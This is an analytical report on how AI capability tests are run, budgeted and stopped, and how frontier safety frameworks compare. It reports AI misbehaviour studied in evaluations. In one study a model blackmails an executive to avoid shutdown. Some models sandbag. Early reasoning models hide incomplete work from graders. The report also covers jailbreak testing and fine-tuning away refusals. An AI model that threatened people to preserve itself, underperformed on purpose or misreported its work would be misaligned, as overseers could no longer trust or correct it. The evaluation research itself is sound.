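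Skilled people may keep finding improvements for longer than agents do. Liu and colleagues also compared two agents with past human contestants on a programming contest problem. The agents levelled off within about a day, while the people kept improving for days, and the ten best overtook both agents. The contestants were solving the problem themselves rather than helping a model solve it, but a tester also learns from each failed run, so later hours of testing could be more productive than early ones.

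Testers could measure directly how much capability extra effort reveals. Suppose two teams of experienced testers and two of beginners each spend 200 hours on the same model, and an outside body runs their latest agents on unused tasks after every 50 hours. If the experts gained 20 points in the first 50 hours and the beginners needed all 200 to gain as much, a plan that specified only a number of hours would mean very little. Four teams would be too few for a precise estimate, but their score curves would at least show whether progress slows near 200 hours. An easier first step would be for developers to publish the development scores that the sample plan already requires after every 100 hours.

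### When AI agents do the eliciting

Staff hours are an even less useful measure of effort when an AI agent does most of the elicitation. The model that Wei and colleagues tested could rewrite its own prompts and redesign its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to plan and use tools. It looked at earlier workflows and their scores on the development tasks, then proposed a new one. Measured in staff hours, that search would show almost no effort, although the agent might try more designs in a night than a person could in a month.

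Wei and colleagues separate the computation an attacker uses to improve an agent beforehand from the computation the agent uses during the attack. This distinction is also useful in preregistered plans, because a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt does not cover the search for a better scaffold, which might take billions. If a team reported only the total, readers could not tell whether it had searched for a long time and then run short attempts, or skipped the search and run very long ones.

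The skill of the eliciting agent also matters. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes agents that choose training data for another model. They raised its scores, but tended to make small changes to what they already had unless the scaffold forced them to search more widely. A hundred experiments from such an agent might test fewer distinct approaches than ten from a person with more varied ideas, so the number of experiments is a poor measure of effort unless the log also records how much they differed.

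Automation also makes one form of preregistration much easier. Louis Thomson built Prism, a system in which several Claude agents investigate how an AI test works. Before each experiment, the main agent writes down competing hypotheses that the results could prove wrong. Other agents then suggest changes to the test, run the different versions and compare the model's behaviour. The main agent records every decision and finding.

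Thomson used Prism to study whether a model would blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, which is a test of behaviour rather than capability. After one written request, Prism's agents ran three investigations of three rounds each without human help. In one experiment, they removed sentences that encouraged the model to act independently. They also ran a version with neutral sentences of the same length, to check that any effect came from the meaning of the sentences and not just from changing the prompt. They found that small changes led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect blackmail, which the test's own scoring missed.

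A capability team could use the same routine. Few human testers would want to write a formal prediction before each of 300 small changes to a scaffold, but an agent can write one in seconds. Readers would have a dated record of what the agent expected before each result, even though nobody had planned the 300 changes in advance. The software should save each prediction before releasing the result, so the agent cannot rewrite the prediction afterwards.

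The sample cyber plan sets aside $288,000 of its development budget for the search itself. With an AI agent doing most of the elicitation, the team could replace some of the 400 staff hours with commitments like these, which are again only examples:

| Field | Illustrative commitment |
|---|---|
| Eliciting agent | The team registers the exact model, its starting instructions and the tools it can use. |
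| Search budget | $256,000 for 8 passes through the development tasks, and $32,000 for the eliciting agent's own reading and planning |
| Range of methods | At least 1 pass each for changes to prompts, tools, planning and memory, and at least 1 fine-tuning run |
| What counts | A run counts towards the budget only if the agent recorded a new change or a reason for a repeat before starting it. |
| Running out of ideas | If the agent reports that no improvement is left, a fresh agent takes over with its notes and files. |
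| Human work | 2 experienced testers spend 10 hours a week reading failed runs and suggesting ideas the agent has not tried. |
| Comparison with earlier models | The same eliciting agent also works on the developer's previous model, with the same search budget. |

The last commitment is there because the eliciting agent will improve over time, just as a human team's scaffold does. Running the new agent on the old model as well would double the search effort, but it would show how much the old test missed.

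## When testers may stop and what a failure to find a capability shows

An AI agent can keep searching for better prompts and tools for as long as someone pays, so a plan needs a rule for when to stop. Because one genuine success is stronger evidence than many failures, a team can stop soon after a success but needs a good reason to stop after a run of failures.

### Checking a success

A success can be false because the answer leaked into the training data, or because the model found it somewhere it was not supposed to look, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Automatic graders can also pass incomplete work. When OpenAI gave its early reasoning models tasks such as setting up a server to run a language model, some attempts passed the automatic grader, but staff read them and found that the models had left major parts undone without saying so. In several cases, the model had used an easier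 language model than the task required. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes.

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, reports that most of the hacking solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One task was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one worked. This counts as a success because a real attacker would also use the simple technique, but it doesn't show that the model knows the advanced one.

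Testers also worry that a model may solve a task by luck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A model with a 5% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once in five runs 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time. This rule is sensible for comparing generations of models but too strict for a danger test. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet the two-of-five threshold only 8% of the time, yet an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of success. Testers should therefore use repeat runs to measure how often the model succeeds. They can check whether the original success was a lucky guess by reading the transcript to see if the model worked its way to the answer.

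Repeating a success is harder when a model finds a flaw in software that people use. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that such finds depend on timing, tools, luck and the person running the model, and that a disclosed flaw can't be reused as a clean test. Irregular's solution is to bring real systems into a controlled environment, where testers can rerun the model under the same conditions.

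### How much sixty failures prove

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is 4.9%. If the rate were any higher, a team would see that many straight failures less than 5% of the time. For more than about 20 failures, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of failures.

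An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 4.9% success rate, that chance is 99.3% for 100 attempts. Sixty failures in testing therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of success in 10 tries at that rate | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
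|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, testers would need about 5,840 failures, or 58 for every attempt the attacker might make. That would cost about $58,000 at AISI's average of $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens, or up to $9.3 million at the sample cyber plan's cap of $1,600 per attempt. These are worst cases, and the true success rate may be zero, but testers can't establish that from failures alone.

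The sample plan makes five attempts at each of 40 test tasks. If all 200 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.5% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 tries could still have up to a 78% chance of succeeding on an average task. The 78% limit holds even if some tasks are harder than others, because the attacker's chance is highest when all tasks are equally hard. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a bound of this kind for tasks drawn at random from a larger pool.

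Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The older models in *CurveShift* (2026) solved 3.8% of hard problems on a given attempt and only 7.0% at least once in ten attempts. A simulation that treated the attempts as independent predicted 19.6%. An attacker who keeps trying the same target may therefore gain much less than in the worst case. Testers usually learn more from a new task than from a tenth attempt at an old one.

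A low average success rate can also hide a kind of target that the model reliably defeats. If a model fails its one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 7.2%. That result would be consistent with a model that always defeats one of 14 kinds of network and never defeats the others. An attacker with many possible targets would only need to find a network of that kind.

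### A bound for one setup

These figures apply only to the setup that produced the failures. If an agent fails 6,000 times without a tool that the task requires, the upper bound is 0.05%, but the team has learned nothing about how the agent would do with the tool. A team that divides 60 failed attempts equally among six setups can't claim the 4.9% bound for any of them, because ten failures per setup give a bound of 26%.

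A late change to the model has the same effect. In OpenAI's hacking tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks when it had 12 attempts at each. The final version solved 43.0%. A team that tested only the earlier version, however precisely, would have underestimated the released model's success rate on these tasks.

The formula therefore suits the final run on the test set, when the team has frozen the model, prompts and tools. It doesn't show whether the team has searched hard enough for a good setup, so the plan also needs a stopping rule for that search.

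### Stopping at a fixed budget or a first success

A fixed budget is the easiest stopping rule to register and check, and it prevents a team from stopping at a convenient score. But agents often stop long before the limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into efficient tools that could handle large jobs. One agent opened a file with millions of entries and ignored a warning that the software had shown only the beginning. It concluded that there were 49 entries, answered those and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Of the 60 original runs, 39 ended because the agent said it had finished.

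Other agents stop making progress without saying so. On four of the five benchmarks in the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Few used up their tokens. A report should therefore give the number of tokens used as well as the number allowed, and a plan should specify what happens when an agent stops early, such as a fresh start.

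Stopping at the first verified success works well if the question is whether the model can do something at all. Testers don't need the stricter limits that drug researchers use when they check trial results early. If the threshold is a number of tasks, as in the sample plan, the team can stop when it has verified successes on that many.

However, a team that stops this way shouldn't report its results as a success rate. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and many teams each stop at their first success and divide one by their number of attempts. Their estimates will average about 16%, because the lucky teams that succeed on the first or second try report 100% or 50%. To measure the rate, a team needs a separate set of runs whose number it fixes in advance. The team also needs another rule for ending the search if no attempt succeeds.

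### Stopping at a plateau

Under a plateau rule, testers stop searching when more effort no longer improves results. The difficulty is deciding how small a gain counts as no gain. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each doubling of the token budget.

Suppose a team registers a rule to stop when doubling the token budget adds fewer than 6 percentage points to the score. It raises the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens, sees the score go from 5% to 10.4%, and stops. If the capability threshold is 20%, the team will report that the model is well below it. But the model would have reached the threshold with about 14 million tokens, and 30% with 50 million. A 5-point cut-off would have kept the team going to 50 million. The one-point difference would change the safety decision, though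 either cut-off might look reasonable in a plan.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* sets a much stricter limit of one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. AISI's example rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase, which is far above the limit, so it would not count as flat.

A strict standard needs a lot of data, though. If one of a team's 200 runs succeeds in the second half of its token budget, the score rises by half a point, a rate of 1.7 points per tenfold increase in budget. The curve therefore counts as flat only if no run succeeds that late. Even then, 200 independent runs without a late success are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points per tenfold increase. To show with 95% confidence that growth was below one point, the team would need about 1,000 runs.

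The sample cyber plan has a similar weakness because its stopping rule relies partly on the team going 100 hours without solving another development task. A team that still solves a new task every 100 hours on average, at random intervals, would have a 37% chance of solving none in a given 100 hours. Requiring 200 hours without a new solution would reduce this chance to 14% but take up a third of the plan's maximum time.

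A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The software may limit the number of turns, or the agent may lack information it needs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an astronomy task on which the effect of extra time depended on the instructions.

| What the agent knew | Score with a short budget | Score with a long budget |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | −0.429 | −0.713 |
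| How to interact with the task | −0.605 | −0.380 |
| The full procedure | Matched the reference score | Matched the reference score |

More time helped the agents once they knew how to interact with the task. Without extra information, they apparently spent the additional time pursuing a wrong approach, and a tester who saw only those runs could have concluded that more effort was pointless.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent needs more tokens because it keeps running out. One model that Seah and colleagues tested regularly reached its token limit on hacking tasks, but it seemed to use its tokens unproductively, so a higher limit hardly helped. A good plateau rule would therefore let testers stop only once several kinds of effort no longer help, including longer runs, fresh starts and at least one different scaffold.

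### Extrapolating beyond the budget

Testers could also estimate the results of tests too large for them to run. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast the results of repeated attempts by fitting a curve that describes how difficulty varies among tasks. They also devote more of their attempts to the hardest tasks, because easy ones reveal little about what will happen after hundreds of tries. When checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

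Singh and Singh prove that such forecasts depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. For example, suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks and solves 100. It might always solve those 100 and never solve the rest, or it might have a 10% chance on every task. After 100 attempts per task, it would have solved 100 tasks in the first case and nearly all 1,000 in the second.

Testing more tasks once each wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, but a second attempt at each task would. However, with n attempts per task, several patterns of difficulty usually fit the results equally well but predict different results after more attempts. Singh and Singh examined four combinations of models and problem sets, mostly in mathematics. They calculated the highest and lowest chances of still failing after 1,000 attempts that fitted the results of 16 attempts per problem.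 Depending on the combination, the highest was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

The forecasts can still be useful, since the assumed pattern of difficulty may be close to the truth. But Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. They exclude methods in which the model learns from its failures, such as adapting a prompt after each refusal. Both attackers and elicitation teams work this way, so they may succeed sooner than forecast.

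In a safety test, extrapolation is better for raising an alarm than for giving reassurance. If the team in AISI's example had a budget for only 8 million tokens, it would have scores of 5%, 10.4% and 15.8%. If the score kept rising steadily, it would pass 20% at about 14 million tokens. The plan could require the team either to pay for the longer runs or to treat the model as over the threshold.

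### Minimum informative budgets and the cost of a success

If the token budget is too small, a model will almost certainly fail whatever its ability. AISI's minimum informative budget is the smallest budget at which a failure is useful evidence. AISI looks for it by checking whether raising the budget still increases what the model can do. Task length is a rough guide to the budget needed. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A failure at a week-long task with a cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore very little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

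Testers can also use the cost of a success to judge whether a test went far enough. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one task involving a misused encryption method, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so each success cost $224. On another task, in which the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, it succeeded in about 4% of runs, at $965 per success. Irregular considers tasks like these practically solved because many attackers could afford to keep trying.

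If a model never succeeds, testers can't calculate the average cost per success, because they would be dividing by zero. Irregular says they should then report how much they spent, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The bound on the success rate lets testers turn that spending into a minimum average cost per success. If 60 attempts cost $10 each and all fail, the success rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence, so a success with that setup should cost more than about $200 on average. As a rule of thumb, the minimum is a third of the total spent. An unsuccessful $10,000 test therefore supports a minimum of about $3,300, and an unsuccessful $2 test supports one of about 67 cents.

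Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit on the model's ability. How strong a sign it is depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 1.7% success rate has a 36% chance of failing all of 60 attempts, so a team could easily report that the model never solved a task that Irregular would call practically solved.

AISI and Irregular also suggest using cost per success to choose a token budget. Each success is expensive when the budget is very small, because the model rarely succeeds, and when it is very large, because much of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. The cost is lowest somewhere in between. In AISI's example, if every run used its full budget, the cheapest budget would be about 3 million tokens, at which the model would succeed only 8% of the time.

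That budget might suit an attacker who can retry freely, but it would be a poor choice for a safety test. The model's success rate would be almost four times as high at 50 million tokens, and some tasks are impossible with a small budget however many times the model tries. Irregular notes that retrying may also be risky, because one failed attack on a single, well-defended target may alert the defenders. For that kind of attack, the success rate on the first few attempts matters more than the price.

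### Reading the failures

Before counting failures, testers need to know that the model was trying to solve the tasks. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly all of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model entered many of these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged by its pass rate alone, the model would have seemed weak at hacking. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

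Three other models started working but later gave up, one of them with a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. AISI did not repeat the tests with these problems fixed, so it doesn't know how much the scores would have risen.

Faults like these also weaken the statistics. If 18 of a model's 60 failures were refusals, only 42 would count as real attempts, and the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to 6.9%. If the model refused every attempt at a task, the team would have no evidence about that task.

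The table gives some common signs and what they probably mean.

| Sign in the transcript | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals or warnings about usage policy | The team has not tested the ability | Remove the safeguards and rerun |
| Long messages and few commands | The model has given up or can't use the scaffold | Change the instructions or the scaffold |
| Steady progress until the tokens run out | The budget was too small | Raise it |
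| Answers that cover only part of the data | A tool cut off its output | Fix the tool and rerun |
| Good use of tools, but the same wrong idea in every run | The task may be beyond the model | Try fine-tuning, then record a failure if it doesn't help |

When a new model fails a task that its predecessor solved, a team should also rule out a broken setup before treating the failure as a real decline. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, and some of these may be real declines.

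Reading every transcript would take too long, so AISI combined manual reading with keyword searches and a second language model that looked for specific statements. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one such statement cost about £30. AISI recommends actively looking for evidence that a test has gone wrong and publishing the results of these checks with the scores.

### METR and o1

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models and declined to put an upper limit on their capabilities. It had at most two weeks with each model. According to OpenAI's September system card, METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26, o1-mini on August 28 and a later version of o1-preview on September 3, and it finished testing on September 9.

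With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. A team that stopped after the first result could have reported that o1-preview was less capable than models already in use. METR took the quick improvement as a sign that more work would bring further gains. It also saw strong reasoning in the transcripts and many failures that looked fixable, and judged that only a small share of failures reflected fundamental limits of the model.

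METR later tested an early version of the full o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published that December, reports that with a tailored scaffold the model did about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR again declined to treat this as an upper limit. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training, and knowing them might have helped METR fix some of these failures.

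Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. Fixing the faults that caused those 42 failures could raise its score to anywhere from 40% to 82%, depending on how many became successes. Until the faults are fixed, testers can safely say only that the agent would score at least 40%.

OpenAI similarly described its own tests as a lower bound in its December card, and said that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal further abilities. Yet it rated o1 low-risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. A low rating requires some reason to think that the model's true ability is not much higher than its score, and a lower bound doesn't provide one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which also tested o1, called their findings a partial assessment at one point in time.

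Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. Testers can commit in their plan to reporting an inconclusive result if time runs out before they can set an upper limit on a capability. Nobody can then later present their silence as evidence of safety.

### Stating the assumptions

Every negative result depends on assumptions about the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish and justify these assumptions and let outside experts review them. The three main assumptions they list for an existing model are that the developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous task, and that the testers have drawn out enough of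 the model's ability.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. If the concern is misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the third assumption by giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. If the concern is a model that acts on its own, testers have to get close to the limit of its ability, and the model might perform badly on purpose. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumption in that case.

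They would have regulators halt development if a developer's justifications were inadequate. Since they also say that developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions, this rule could stop much of the work on advanced AI, including models that pose little danger. Some governments might accept that, but the case for declaring assumptions doesn't depend on the halting rule. A regulator could require the declaration and then decide separately whether a weak justification calls for a halt, stronger safeguards or more testing.

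Barnett and Thiergart don't ask developers to register their assumptions before testing, but doing so would make the declaration more useful. A team that writes them afterwards can choose whichever ones make its negative result look convincing. For the sample cyber plan, the team could register the following:

| Assumption | Evidence the team would need |
|---|---|
| A model that can't solve these tasks can't break into a small company's network | Security experts look for easier routes that the tasks leave out |
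| The failures reflect the model's ability | A reviewer reads a random sample of transcripts and finds few refusals or faults |
| More tokens would not change the decision | The score is flat at the largest budget, and fresh starts don't raise it |
| Attackers will make no more than 20 attempts at each target | Evidence about how quickly defenders notice and block an attack |
| The result still applies | The team repeats the test after 6 months, or sooner if a much better scaffold appears |

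The last assumption can fail quickly. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored close to zero on the hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Newer models and better setups both contributed, so the rise doesn't show how much the older models could have done with the later setups. A developer that still offers an older model would have to test it again to find out.

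## Whose resources the effort budget should match

The sample cyber plan commits its team to 400 to 600 hours of work and up to $480,000 of computation, but gives no reason for either figure. One way to justify an effort budget is to compare it with what attackers could spend. If a team outworks and outspends every criminal group of concern and still can't get the model to succeed, its negative result is much stronger evidence than one from a team that chose its budget arbitrarily.

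### A test team in place of the attackers

Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, treats a capability test as a way to put an upper limit on harm. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model might insert into company code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the best performance it can, and uses the result to estimate a limit on the real harm. The estimate holds only if the developer elicits the model's capabilities at least as thoroughly as anyone will in practice.

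Developers can't hire the real attackers, so they substitute a bounding adversary, a test team at least as able and well equipped as the people it stands in for. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors form a red team (a group that plays the attacker) to stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. They would also use up the sample plan's 600 hours in less than a day.

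This argument is attractive because nobody has to know the most a model could ever do. The developer only has to compare the labour and skill on each side, but the comparison has to include all the attackers. If ten criminal groups work separately and each has a 10% chance of finding a setup that makes the model succeed, the chance that at least one group finds one is 65%. A test team that matches a single group has only a 10% chance of finding one first.

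Developers can sometimes check whether their team is as good as the people it replaces. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards from April to September, and declared the goal met in October. This tested safeguards rather than capabilities, and bounty hunters are only stand-ins for attackers, but a capability team could use this method by giving outside specialists the same model and tasks and seeing whether they get further.

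### When the model may be holding back

Clymer calls this kind of work human-bounding elicitation. A second kind, generalization-bounding elicitation, accounts for the possibility that a model does worse in the test than it would in use. To do this, the developer replaces the model with a version that is at least as dangerous as the original could turn out to be.

A model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), be averse to harmful tasks, or imitate what a person would say instead of working out the best answer. Ordinary helpfulness training will probably remove such a habit if it appears across many tasks, but is less likely to if it appears only on the few tasks that matter most.

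Training on the dangerous tasks themselves can also miss such a habit. Clymer imagines a developer who has ten of these tasks, trains the model on five, and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only when asked to collude with another model, and that task is among the five used for testing, the training may never affect the habit.

Human examples can also be poor training data. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might therefore do worse than one that uses its own methods.

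For this second purpose, an attacker's funds are the wrong measure, because they have no bearing on how much training it takes to expose an ability that a model conceals. Clymer would instead test the elicitation method on models that researchers have trained to underperform, as in the password-locked experiments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that if OpenAI finds that a model can and does sandbag, it should either find a method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's true score.

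Clymer doubted that models at the time could sandbag selectively. A developer would need new evidence to assume the same of today's models, so a plan should budget separately for the two kinds of elicitation.

### Secure servers and published weights

The comparison with attackers is simplest when a model runs on the developer's own servers and the conditions of its use stay fixed. The developer can treat changing conditions as a series of fixed periods and rerun its tests in each one. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both attackers and the red team can read about it. If the new tests show a dangerous capability, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

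A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, because anyone can keep a copy and improve it for years. Clymer doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for the whole machine learning research community, and simple arithmetic supports this. If 2,000 enthusiasts each spent five hours a week on a model, they would put in 520,000 hours in a year. Clymer's 100 contractors would need two and a half years to match that.

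Rerunning the tests after a model's weights are released would still reveal the danger, but the developer couldn't recall the copies, so it has to forecast before release what other people will manage to do with the model. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a private model, so the argument for a modest effort budget there also depends on the developer's security.

### What the rules ask for

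OpenAI's framework requires tests to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They aim for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights.

The right budget therefore depends on which attacker the threat model describes. For biology, OpenAI's High threshold covers help for novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background. A model can reach the Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A team that prompts like a novice could run a fair test for High but a badly inadequate one for Critical.

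This version of the framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also aimed to match realistic attackers, and listed scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting among the resources they might have. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead aimed to give the model scaffolding suited to the systems that people would probably build with it. That is a weaker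 standard if a determined attacker would do more to draw out the model's capabilities than an ordinary software company would.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. For model evaluations, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that guards against both under-elicitation and deception by the model, which covers both of Clymer's purposes. At a minimum, signatories must test the model with the tools and scaffolding they expect it to have in use, and match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse it.

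In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that testers work out what attackers "would realistically achieve given their resources and available alternatives." Considering alternatives can justify a smaller budget, since a criminal who could get the same help from a free model has little reason to spend months on a protected one. But a developer could abuse this reasoning by assuming that every attacker would give up early and go elsewhere.

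The Forum suggests that when a new model is only slightly better than the last, developers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation instead of measuring it. This would save money, but the estimates may be unreliable, because Starace found that changing the scaffold affected some models far more than others. The Forum also warns that attackers can combine models with different strengths. Turtayev and colleagues did this when they had o1-preview write plans for GPT-4o. A preregistered plan should therefore include other companies' models in its list of permitted methods.

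None of these documents gives an attacker's resources in hours, tokens or dollars. Two teams whose testing budgets differed a hundredfold could therefore both claim to match "realistic" attackers.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company justified why its elicitation was strong enough to match that of potential attackers. To score highly, the company also had to give details, such as how much computation it used for fine-tuning.

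Each criterion had a checklist and a scale from 0% to 100%. One researcher initially scored the criteria shown here, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The table gives the results for matching attackers and for two related criteria.

| Company | Matching attackers' elicitation | Allowing for later improvements | Committing to regular retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% |
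| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored best on matching attackers and worst on retesting. In its framework, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, but promises to reassess its tests only "as needed". Naver had the opposite pattern. It committed to testing every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, but didn't explain how its testers would match an attacker, and frequent tests are of little use if each one is weak.

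Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written promises. They did not check whether companies kept those promises or whether the tests were any good, and a company with strong private practices could score badly. They also acknowledge that the scores involve judgment and that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded.

The wording has some legal weight, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to match a "realistic" attacker if the company never said how much work that involved.

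### A worst-case test before publishing weights

OpenAI ran a test on this scale before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

They first trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own training systems. For biology, the model browsed the web while practising tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, it practised capture-the-flag exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

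The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly raised the biological capability available to everyone. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill whose questions had not leaked. It also replaced an outdated virology test.

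Few criminals could match OpenAI's training staff and equipment, so the study is good evidence about what most attackers could have done in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what they can do now, because someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can today use a much stronger model to write training examples for it and improve its scaffold.

### From one attacker to a budget

Suppose a developer is worried about a criminal group that extorts small companies. The group has two people who can build AI agents, and they will spend 13 weeks preparing. It has $200,000 for computation during that time, then another $100,000 for attacks on 50 companies, or $2,000 per company. These figures are invented, but a developer could ask law enforcement and security firms for realistic ones.

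The table converts the group's resources into a minimum budget and compares it with the sample cyber plan. The token figures are based on AISI's average cost of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens.

| Resource | What the group has | Minimum for the test | Sample cyber plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | 2 people for 13 weeks | 1,040 hours | 400 to 600 hours |
| Computation for preparation | $200,000 | $200,000, or up to 1 trillion tokens | Up to $480,000 |
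| Computation for each target | $2,000 | $2,000, or up to 10 billion tokens | Up to $8,000, for 5 attempts |
| Training, if the weights are secure | Any fine-tuning service the developer sells | The same service, plus a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Up to 3 runs |
| Training, if the weights are public | $50,000 of the preparation money | About 11,000 hours on a high-end chip | Up to 3 runs |

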